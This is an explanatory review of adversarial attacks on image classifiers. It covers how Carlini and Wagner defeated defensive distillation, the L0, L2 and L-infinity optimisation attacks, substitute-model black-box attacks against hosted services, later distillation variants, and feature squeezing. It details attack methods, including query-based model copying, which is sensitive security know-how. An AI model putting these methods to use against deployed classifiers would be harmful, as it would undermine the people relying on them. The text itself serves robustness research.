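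Rounding errors still affect evaluations of newer defences. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) derives a scaling factor that minimises these errors, refining the method of dividing the logits by a constant.

The argument about scale doesn't fully settle whether distillation helps, because a distilled network's logits are not an exact multiple of an undistilled network's. The distilled network is trained separately, on different labels, which may have moved the class boundaries. Scaling alone cannot have made the network more robust, but testing whether distillation helped in some other way requires an attack with working gradients.

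### The first break

In their July 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA. The essential one was to compute the derivatives from

$$\hat{F}(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

instead of from the saturated probabilities. The network under attack stays the same, and so do its labels. The attacker only divides the logits by $T$ when choosing which pixel to change.

They also replaced JSMA's product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$, where $\alpha$ measures how much changing a pixel raises the target class's score and $\beta$ measures how much it raises the scores of all the other classes. They searched over single pixels instead of pairs, which they estimated was 768 times more efficient.

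The switch to probabilities helps explain why single pixels suffice. Probabilities add up to 1, so $\beta = -\alpha$ for every pixel, and any pixel that raises the target class's probability lowers the total for the other classes. With logits, raising the target and lowering the others are separate conditions, which is why JSMA needed pairs. Because $\beta = -\alpha$, the product and the difference also rank the useful pixels in the same order. Carlini and Wagner report slightly better results with the difference, but in exact arithmetic the choice could only matter when no pixel has a positive derivative.

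On an MNIST network distilled at $T=100$, the modified attack reached the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time, changing an average of 36.4 pixels under the original limit of 112. The unmodified attack had succeeded on 0.45% of attempts in the original experiments. The modified version also worked at every other temperature tested between 1 and 100.

Against an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. It did better against the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. A better benchmark is the original JSMA's 95.89% success rate against an undistilled network. By that standard, distillation provided no measurable protection against a version of JSMA tuned to it.

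### Why JSMA also fails on the raw logits

JSMA originally used derivatives of the logits, which the softmax cannot cause to vanish because they do not pass through it. According to Carlini and Wagner, this version of the attack also fails on distilled networks, but for a different reason.

The rule for choosing pixels gives equal weight to all changes in the logits, although their effects on the probabilities differ greatly. The probabilities may change completely if the largest logit falls from 10 to 0, but if the smallest rises from −100 to −90, its probability remains practically zero. Suppose that changing a pair of pixels would raise the target's logit by 10 and one very low logit from −40 to −20. This would help the attacker, because the low logit would still have almost no effect on the probabilities. But the sum of the other classes' logits would rise by 20, so $\beta$ would be positive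 and the rule would exclude the pair.

Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation makes this flaw worse by multiplying the logits by $T$, but that cannot be the full explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100, so their signs and the ranking of the pairs stay the same, and JSMA would pick the same pixels as before. Distillation must also have changed how the logits vary relative to each other, perhaps by making the very low ones more sensitive to changes in the image.

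### The Carlini-Wagner attacks

Repairing JSMA showed that the defence failed against one adapted attack. In a longer 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner designed three attacks to find adversarial examples as close as possible to the original inputs, one each for the L2, L0 and L-infinity distances. These attacks later became standard tests for new defences.

All three start from the minimisation in the first section, where the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network output class $t$. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a function $f$ that gradient descent can reduce:

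$$\text{minimise } \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The function $f$ must be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class $t$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of reaching that target relative to staying close to the original input.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ on undistilled networks. Those based on differences between probabilities often failed, and one found adversarial examples for randomly chosen targets only 44% of the time. The usual training loss always succeeded, but it produced changes about 25% larger on average than the best candidate did, which uses the gap between two logits.

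Using probabilities in an attack's loss causes problems even without distillation. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the logit of the target class rises almost linearly, so the class's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the gradient of the loss averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to move the image at the start is therefore about a million times too large near the end, where the attack pushes the image towards the target class with little regard to distance. Distillation flattens the start of the curve further, until the computer rounds its slope to zero.

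The function they chose is

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The first part is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it changes from positive to negative when the target takes the lead. The floor at $-\kappa$ stops the attack from pushing that lead beyond $\kappa$, and from then on the attack only reduces the distance. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack searches for an image that barely crosses the boundary. A larger $\kappa$ produces images that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

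For the logits 5, 1 and 0, with the second class as the target, $f$ is 4, and in the distilled network it is 400. The gradient is $\nabla Z_1 - \nabla Z_2$, which contains no exponentials and so does not vanish when the logits grow. In this example it becomes 100 times larger. The attacker can compensate by making $c$ 100 times smaller, which gives the two minimisation problems the same solution when $\kappa = 0$.

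The gap does depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradients, and they propose dividing the gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. But adjusting $c$ is enough for the scales that distillation produces.

**Keeping the image valid.** Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can cut off values outside that range after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that build up momentum over several steps. Cutting them off inside $f$ instead creates flat regions in which a pixel can get stuck far outside the range. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by writing each pixel as

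$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

and optimising over $w_i$. The function $\tanh$ takes any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid whatever $w_i$ is.

**The L2 attack.** With these pieces in place, the attacker searches for the $w$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \left\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right).$$

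The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a value of $c$, and minimise the expression with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.
2. If the result reaches the target class, try a smaller $c$; if not, try a larger one. Continue by binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works.
3. Repeat from several random starting points near the original image, since gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution.
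4. Round every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If the rounding undoes the attack, adjust single pixels until it works again.

The choice of $c$ affects both whether the attack succeeds and how much it changes the image. In one test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the changes were larger than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. When comparing the candidates for $f$, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. This required far more computation than the single step of the fast gradient sign method, but none of their attacks took longer than a few minutes per image.

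The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. The first run may change every pixel. After each run, the attacker multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification. The attacker then fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value and runs the L2 attack on the rest. This repeats until the L2 attack fails. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding them.

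**The L-infinity attack.** This distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so its gradient says nothing about the others. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, gradient descent reduces the first while the second grows, and the two keep trading places. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (\delta_i - \tau)^+ ,$$

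where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack keeps all the changes below it, the attacker lowers it by 10% and tries again, stopping when this no longer works.

### Distances with and without distillation

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same architectures as the original distillation paper and a temperature of 100. Every attack succeeded on every image, with and without distillation.

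The 100% success rate means little by itself, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image. Without a limit, an attacker could reach any class by replacing the whole image with a picture of that class. The useful measure is the distance between the original image and the altered one. The following figures are averages for randomly chosen target classes.

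| | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 attack (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 attack | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity attack | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, distillation increased the average distance to an adversarial example by between 12% and 25%. Papernot and colleagues had estimated a much larger gain in robustness, from about 12 changed pixels to 110 for the easiest wrong class. By the same measure, the L0 attack needed 10 pixels with distillation and 8.5 without it. The distilled network still had adversarial examples close to the original images, but JSMA had failed to find them.

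On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance was 82% larger with distillation and the L-infinity distance 77% larger, so the attacker had to make changes nearly twice as large. These figures do not quite fit Carlini and Wagner's statement that distillation "added almost no value", or their description of the L-infinity distances as about equal. The increase is too large to dismiss as rounding, but its cause is unclear. The class boundaries may have moved further from the images, or the attack may have been worse at finding the smallest possible changes on the distilled network. The comparison also does not show how much the distance varies between two ordinary networks trained in the same way.

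Even taken at face value, the increase gives little security. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about 0.011, or less than 3 of the 255 steps between black and white. Even if an attacker doubles this change, the image still looks the same to a person.

The undistilled results also undermine Papernot and colleagues' premise that existing attacks were approximately optimal. On undistilled MNIST networks, JSMA needed to change an average of 45 pixels when it used probabilities and 56 when it used logits, while the new L0 attack needed 16. Because JSMA was so far from optimal, its failure gave little information about how close the nearest adversarial example was.

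The L-BFGS attack fails on a distilled network with its usual loss, but Carlini and Wagner found that it works again when the loss uses the logit gap. They add that dividing the logits by $T$ would also fix the attack. Neither change alters the optimiser or the network, so the failure must have come from the loss.

### Temperature and transfer

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the original temperature experiment, training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original, JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose. But with the L2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

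This is stronger evidence against the defence than the break at $T=100$, because it reproduces the original trend and then shows that the trend disappears when the attack improves. It also suggests that temperature did not cause the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST. The second round of training or chance differences between networks may have caused it. The experiment did not cover CIFAR-10, where the increase was larger.

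Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and gave them to a distilled one. An example that barely crosses the ordinary network's boundary may fall on the correct side of the distilled network's boundary, so they used $\kappa$ to produce examples that the ordinary network misclassified with high confidence.

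Carlini and Wagner began with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples made for the first network that also fooled the second rose steadily as $\kappa$ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. At $\kappa=20$, the first network assigns the target class a probability about 500 million times that of any other class. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at $T=100$, the success rate again reached 100%, but only at $\kappa=40$.

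Gradient masking cannot prevent this attack, since the attacker computes every gradient on an undefended network. The higher $\kappa$ suggests that distillation made transfer somewhat harder, but a larger $\kappa$ also requires a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner report transfer rates by $\kappa$ rather than by the size of that change, so the test measures robustness less precisely than the direct attacks do. It still shows that the distilled network shares the ordinary network's weaknesses.

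The inventors of the defence accepted these findings. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel write that attackers can evade the original method either with optimisation attacks or with examples transferred from an undefended substitute model. They attribute the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking, and say that distillation destroyed the gradients other attacks needed "instead of reducing the model's error".

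### The puzzle of the fast gradient sign method

Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remained effective against the fast gradient sign method even after they divided the logits by $T$. The division should have repaired this attack too if saturation was the only obstacle, and they write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon".

If the distilled network's logits were exactly $T$ times those of an ordinary network, dividing them by $T$ would give the ordinary network's logits, and the attack would succeed as often as it does on that network. If the attack still fails after this division, distillation must have changed more than the scale of the logits.

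There is little evidence for this. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate and cite the July 2016 note by Papernot and McDaniel, which does not mention dividing the logits. The results in that note could therefore come entirely from gradients that had rounded to zero.

A later experiment in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) supports that reading of the note. Ross and Doshi-Velez distilled networks at $T=50$ and attacked them on MNIST and on images of house numbers and letters. On MNIST and the letters, the gradients vanished and the fast gradient sign method usually returned the original image unchanged, which made the distilled networks look robust. This apparent robustness disappeared when they were given adversarial images made on other networks.

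They also tried the targeted form of the method, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. This time the gradients did not vanish, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others. The formula for the gradient explains the difference. For a target class $t$ it becomes

$$\nabla_x \text{loss}(x,t) = -(1-F_t)\,\nabla_x Z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} F_i\, \nabla_x Z_i .$$

When a saturated network still outputs the correct class $y$, $F_t$ is almost 0 and $F_y$ is almost 1. The gradient is then $\nabla Z_y - \nabla Z_t$, which is the gradient of the logit gap that Carlini and Wagner use.

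This seems to conflict with their finding that L-BFGS, also a targeted attack, fails on distilled networks. Whether distillation stops a targeted attack may depend on how the loss function is coded. A program that first computes the probability $F_t$ gets zero and then has to take its logarithm. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits avoids this problem.

Ross and Doshi-Velez explain why the method fails at $T=1$, but they did not test it after division by $T$. The closest thing to an explanation for that case is a hypothesis in the black-box paper by Papernot and colleagues that distillation reduces the gradients in a small neighbourhood around each training image. Smaller gradients alone would not stop an attack that uses only their signs. But if the network is nearly flat close to the image and steeper further away, the direction measured at the starting point may be a poor guide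 to a step as large as $\epsilon = 0.3$. Unlike a single-step attack, an attack that takes many steps can correct its direction along the way.

Whatever the reason, the single-step attack's failure does not show that the network was robust to changes of up to 0.3, the limit Papernot and McDaniel allowed. On distilled MNIST networks, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack reached a random target class with an average change of 0.18, and the hardest target class for each image with an average change of 0.25. Most of the images therefore had adversarial examples well within that limit. The single-step attack is also weak against undefended networks when it has to reach a particular class. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on ordinary MNIST networks, it reached a random target only 42% of the time, even with $\epsilon$ as large as necessary.

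## Could defensive distillation be repaired?

In 2017, two of the defence's inventors tried to fix two failures in it. Training at an ordinary temperature prevents the first, vanishing gradients. The second, vulnerability to attacks built on a substitute model, is harder to fix because those attacks don't use the defended network's gradients.

### Attacking a substitute

In the transfer test described above, Carlini and Wagner trained the undefended network on images from the same dataset as the target's. In their paper on black-box attacks, Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can manage with far less. Their attacker has no access to the training data and sees only the label the target gives each input, without any probabilities. The attacker

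1. collects a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit;
2. chooses an architecture for the substitute that suits the task;
3. sends the images to the target and records its labels;
4. trains the substitute on the labelled images;
5. makes a new image from each existing one, adds the new images to the set and returns to step 3;
6. after several rounds, makes adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them to the target.

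The fifth step keeps the number of queries manageable. Papernot and colleagues first tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful. They then computed each new image from an existing image $x$ as

$$x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x F(x)_c\right),$$

where $F$ is the current substitute, $c$ is the label the target gave to $x$, and $\lambda$ is a small step such as 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help it to copy the target's class boundaries. The set doubles in each round, from 100 images to 6,400 after six. If the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

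The researchers tried this on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine learning service, had trained for them on MNIST. Starting from 150 MNIST images, they trained a substitute that recognised 81.20% of test digits, compared with about 95% for the target. They then applied the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon=0.3$ to the substitute, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. They repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. That substitute recognised only 67% of test digits, but the target misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, the attack achieved success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% with 800 queries.

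None of these services used defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues distilled their own MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to the distilled networks, but succeeded at all three temperatures when they computed the gradients on a substitute. They trained the substitute on labels alone at $T=1$, so it has ordinary gradients however saturated the target is.

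The same paper shows that transfer attacks can fail. After adversarial training at $\epsilon=0.15$, a direct attack at $\epsilon=0.3$ fooled the network on 10.12% of images, while an attack through a substitute fooled it on 38.54%. An attacker using a substitute knows less about the network, so the higher rate suggests that the direct attack lacked useful gradients. After training at $\epsilon=0.3$, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. Papernot and colleagues used only a single-step attack, so these figures don't establish robustness. But they suggest that a repaired defence could resist transfer if it changed the class boundaries as well as the gradients.

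A defender might also try to stop the attacker from training a substitute. Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The best defense is a good offense*, proposed slightly altering a model's output probabilities so that a copy trained on them would be useless for an attack. If the top class stays the same, this cannot affect an attacker who uses only labels. Some recent papers use "distillation defence" to mean protection against copying a model, which is different from defensive distillation.

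### Further attacks on the original defence

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, attacked distilled networks with and without access to their logits. With access, they reduced Carlini and Wagner's logit gap while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. On CIFAR-10, across a wide range of temperatures, this attack reached nearly every target class when each pixel could change by about 10 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 7 for an undistilled network. Distillation therefore made the attack slightly harder, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's results on the same dataset.

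Without the logits, they relied on the identity

$$\log F(x)_i - \log F(x)_j = Z(x)_i - Z(x)_j .$$

An attacker who sees exact probabilities can thus calculate the logit gap, but on a distilled network some probabilities round to zero and their logarithms become infinite. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues added a small constant to each probability. They also added random noise to the image at every step of the search. Against a network distilled at $T=5$, the noise raised the success rate from about 20% to over 85%, but at $T=100$ the attack succeeded only about 35% of the time. They did better by transferring adversarial examples from the $T=5$ network. These examples fooled networks distilled at higher temperatures almost as often as they fooled the $T=5$ network.

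Liu and colleagues present this as the first black-box attack on distilled networks, although the substitute-model attack came earlier. It is also unclear to what extent their direct attack is black-box. It updates the image with the Adam optimiser, which needs a gradient, and their description of the algorithm doesn't explain how an attacker who sees only probabilities would get one. The 35% is therefore a poor guide to how well distillation at $T=100$ withstands black-box attacks.

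### The 2017 variant

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel designed a version of the defence to withstand both optimisation attacks and transfer attacks. They kept the two rounds of training but changed the labels and added an outlier class, into which the second network should put suspicious inputs.

The new labels depend on how uncertain the first network is about each training image. The defender measures this with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Dropout normally serves to reduce overfitting during training, but here the defender leaves it on afterwards and runs the same image through the network $N$ times. Each pass $m$ gives slightly different logits $z^m(x)$, and the uncertainty is their average squared distance from the mean logits $\bar z(x)$:

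$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_j \left(z^m_j(x) - \bar z_j(x)\right)^2 .$$

The defender divides $\sigma(x)$ by the largest value found for any image, which gives a number $u(x)$ between 0 and 1. The second network then trains on labels that assign

- $1-\alpha\,u(x)$ to the correct class,
- $\alpha\,u(x)$ to the outlier class,
- 0 to every other class.

With $\alpha=0.9$, the value used in the main tests, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. Above about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class gets the larger share, and the second network learns to reject the image. With a higher $\alpha$, the network therefore catches more adversarial examples, but when $\alpha$ is 1 or above, it also rejects more clean images.

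Little of the original defence remains. Both networks train and run at $T=1$, which removes the cause of the oversized logits. The labels no longer show which wrong classes resemble the right one, information that Papernot and colleagues had credited for the original method's success.

The variant also adds a term to the training loss, intended to help against small changes:

$$-\gamma \cdot \max\left(\max_{j \neq l,n} Z(x)_j - Z(x)_l,\; \kappa\right),$$

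where $l$ is the correct class, $n$ is the outlier class, $\gamma = 0.0005$ and $\kappa=40$. The signs in this formula look wrong. The term is constant unless a wrong class leads the correct one by more than 40, and beyond that point a larger lead for the wrong class lowers the loss. The authors probably meant to reward a lead for the correct class. Even then, a network could increase that lead by scaling up its logits, which moves no class boundary.

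They tested the variant only on MNIST, with three attacks: the fast gradient method, JSMA, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. These fooled an undefended network on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images. They counted an attack on the variant as a failure if the network chose either the original class or the outlier class. The variant stopped a large share of the examples from the first two attacks when their L2 distance was below 4. The optimisation attack could still evade the variant when the attack's confidence parameter was between 2 and 2.5.

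Neither the fast gradient method nor JSMA searches for the smallest L2 change, so an attack that does might succeed within an L2 distance of 4. If no attack could, that distance would be impressive, since Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network.

The defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.41% to 97.28%, an increase of about 70% in errors. It misclassified fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. The defender must also run every training image through the first network repeatedly, though the benefit levelled off at about 20 passes.

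To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on substitute networks and tried them on the defended network. The substitutes had the same architecture and training data as the defended network, and some were undefended while others were trained with the variant. The transferred examples fooled the defended network about as often as direct attacks did. If the variant had only hidden its gradients, the transferred examples should have worked noticeably better than direct attacks, so this is useful evidence against masking. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because both tests used the same three attacks.

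Papernot and McDaniel gave their attacks full access to the defended network but did not design an attack specifically for it. The untargeted fast gradient method, for example, only pushes an image away from its correct class, and may push it into the outlier class, where it counts as detected. An adaptive attack would search for the smallest change that raises the logit of a wrong class above those of the correct class and the outlier class. The two targeted attacks did aim at ordinary classes, but JSMA is a weak search method even on undefended networks. The later attacks by Liu and colleagues targeted the original procedure, so they do not show whether the variant would survive. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

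### Learning from a robust teacher

Later researchers had more success by combining distillation with adversarial training. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, first tested how much robustness a student gains from distillation alone. They trained an ordinary ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and distilled it at $T=30$ into a second ResNet18. The student classified 94.92% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

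The attack worked here without any of the changes it needed against the 2015 defence, probably because this teacher had been trained at an ordinary temperature, so the student had no oversized logits to match.

Goldblum and colleagues then proposed a method in which the teacher is already robust and the student trains on attacked images. The student's weights $\theta$ minimise the average over the training images of

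$$\alpha T^2\,\text{KL}\big(S_\theta(x+\delta),\,F(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}\big(S_\theta(x),y\big),$$

where $F$ is the teacher, $S_\theta$ is the student and $y$ is the correct class. Both networks divide their logits by $T$ during training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The change $\delta$ is the one within the perturbation budget that most increases the student's loss, and ten steps of projected gradient descent approximate it. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that result from dividing the logits. In most of the experiments $\alpha$ is 1, which leaves only the first term.

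The teacher is given the clean image and the student the attacked one, so the student learns to match the teacher's clean-image output even under attack. In 2015 both networks were given only clean images, and neither had learned to withstand an attack. The following results separate the effects of the two changes. In all of them the student is MobileNetV2, a lightweight network with about 2.3 million weights, and the teacher is a ResNet18. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack.

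| | Student trains on clean images | Student trains on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 38.21% | 50.22% |

With adversarial training and no teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 46.90% accuracy under attack. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on attacked images, and a robust teacher adds a few points. A student with an ordinary teacher does slightly worse than one with no teacher. The gain from a robust teacher also held under a longer attack of 1,000 steps, where a student with a larger teacher had 49.98% accuracy, compared with 46.51% for adversarial training alone.

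Students can even surpass their teachers. The adversarially trained ResNet18 scored 44.46% under attack, but a second ResNet18 distilled from it scored 51.21%.

Temperature, which accounted for the apparent success of the 2015 defence, matters little here. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled the robust ResNet18 into MobileNetV2 using clean images, the student's robust accuracy was 35.44% at $T=1$ and between 38% and 39% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100. Robust distillation also requires adversarial examples, which the original defence did not. Training took about 41 hours, as long as ordinary adversarial training, while distillation on clean images took about 5.

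### Why more robust teachers can produce worse students

Goldblum and colleagues found that a stronger teacher did not always produce a more robust student. When they distilled on clean images from a larger network with a robust accuracy of 56.61%, the student reached only 21.69%, far below the 38.21% it had reached with the weaker ResNet18 as its teacher. Training on attacked images fixed this in their experiments, but the problem returned with later, stronger teachers.

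Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, compared publicly available robust teachers on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 student from each teacher and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of attacks. The teachers below are all wide residual networks, named by depth and then width. The last column gives the share of adversarial examples made by attacking the student that also affected the teacher.

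| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Examples that transfer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The same student reached 46.46% without a teacher, using a form of adversarial training called TRADES, so two of these teachers made it less robust. The smallest teacher in the table produced the worst student, so the earlier explanation that a small student cannot imitate a much larger network cannot fully account for these results.

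Lee and Chung attribute the difference to the teacher's overconfidence. An example that fools the student often has no effect on a very robust teacher, which still gives the correct class almost all the probability. Its soft label is then practically a hard label, and the student loses the benefit of learning from a teacher. Such students overfit, so their robust accuracy keeps rising on training images while it falls on test images. Under a 20-step attack, the student of WRN-94-16 ended 5.44 percentage points below its best result, compared with 0.15 points for the student of WRN-34-10.

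Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Lee and Chung kept the same effective teacher, WRN-70-16, but mixed increasing amounts of the correct hard label into its outputs. As the labels became more confident, the student's behaviour under attack varied more from one training set to another. Across their experiments, this variation accompanied overfitting.

Their remedy weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so images for which the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class hardly count. With WRN-94-16 as the teacher, this raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier method. With a teacher that already worked well, it made almost no difference (52.69% against 52.55%). A defender would therefore still do better to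 use that teacher, although it is less robust, than to apply the remedy to WRN-94-16.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, ask why confident labels do this damage. They trained 60 robust models of each architecture and looked for training images that none of them had learned to classify robustly. Of the 50,000 training images, they found 5,217 for ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for a much larger network. A large teacher can thus be confident about images that a small student cannot learn robustly. Lee and Chung argue that the student then matches the teacher's answer by memorising noise peculiar to each image, and that an attacker can exploit what it has memorised.

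They prove this for a simplified two-layer student that cannot represent one of the two features the teacher uses. If the teacher is confident on images with that missing feature, the student's robust test error stays near or above one half, even on images with the other feature, which the student has learned. If the teacher is uncertain on images with the missing feature, the error approaches zero. The proof assumes that the student cannot represent this feature, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it operates in real networks.

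Experiments on real images support the same explanation. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones, the student of a confident teacher became less robust, while the robustness of an uncertain teacher's student hardly changed. They also used five distillation methods to compare a teacher with an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images and one with an average of 1.882 (the maximum for ten classes is about 2.3). The students' robust accuracy averaged 40.68% with the first teacher and 50.59% with the second. These teachers also differ in architecture and training, so the experiment with replaced images is the better test of the explanation.

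Lee and Chung recommend choosing a teacher by its entropy on images that an adversarially trained reference model fails to learn. Across the public models they tested, this entropy predicted the student's robustness well, whereas more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. The same two researchers wrote both papers. The highest robust accuracy they report for a ResNet-18 student is about 53%, so an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can still make it misclassify nearly half of the test images.

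## How does feature squeezing work, and what did it achieve?

Feature squeezing changes the image rather than how the network is trained, as defensive distillation does. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) starts from the idea that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers extra room to hide their changes. For example, people recognise a digit as easily in black and white as in 256 shades of grey. Removing surplus detail from an ordinary image should therefore hardly affect the network's output. If the output changes a lot, it probably depended on that detail, and the image is probably adversarial.

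Xu and colleagues first tested how much image detail a network needs. When they reduced the MNIST test images to black and white, accuracy fell only from 99.30% to 99.24%, with 19 new mistakes and 13 old ones corrected. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell much further, from 92.57% to 34.40%, when each colour component could take only two values. A network trained on such images reached 77.00%, so they still contain much of the information the task requires. But a defender who wants to keep the existing network has to preserve more detail. With 32 values per colour component, that network scored 91.76%.

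### Three ways to squeeze an image

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to a coarser scale. To leave $b$ bits, the defender computes

$$s_b(x) = \frac{\text{round}\left((2^b-1)\,x\right)}{2^b-1}.$$

With $b=1$, squeezing rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 0.1 to 0.4, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 0.4 to 0.7, the original value rounds to 0 and the new one to 1, so squeezing enlarges the change from 0.3 to 1. A change of 0.3 can only affect the rounded value if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and MNIST digits contain few such pixels because they are mostly black background and white strokes.

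The values in a photograph are spread more evenly. At 4 bits, the levels are about 0.067 apart. If an attacker adds 0.012 to every value, about 18% of the values move up a whole level and the rest round to the same level as before. Rounding therefore breaks up the attacker's pattern, but the average change is still 0.012.

Median smoothing moves a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a 3×3 window contains eight values of 0.1 and one of 1, the median is 0.1, so the bright pixel disappears. A 2×2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues use the larger. This also removes an isolated bright pixel, but a pair can survive, because the values 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1 give a result of 1. An attacker would need five bright pixels to get the same result in a 3×3 window.

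Non-local smoothing averages parts of the image that look alike, even if they are some distance apart. In its standard form, the new value of pixel $p$ is

$$x'(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,x(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}, \qquad w(p,q) = e^{-d(p,q)^2/h^2},$$

where $q$ runs over a search window around $p$, $d(p,q)$ measures the difference between the small patches around the two pixels, and $h$ sets the strength of the filter. Averaging many similar patches of sky cancels out noise but keeps the outline of an aeroplane sharp. Xu and colleagues write the settings as three numbers, so "13-3-2" means a 13×13 search window, 3×3 patches and a strength of 2. They did not use this squeezer on MNIST because handwritten digits contain too few similar patches.

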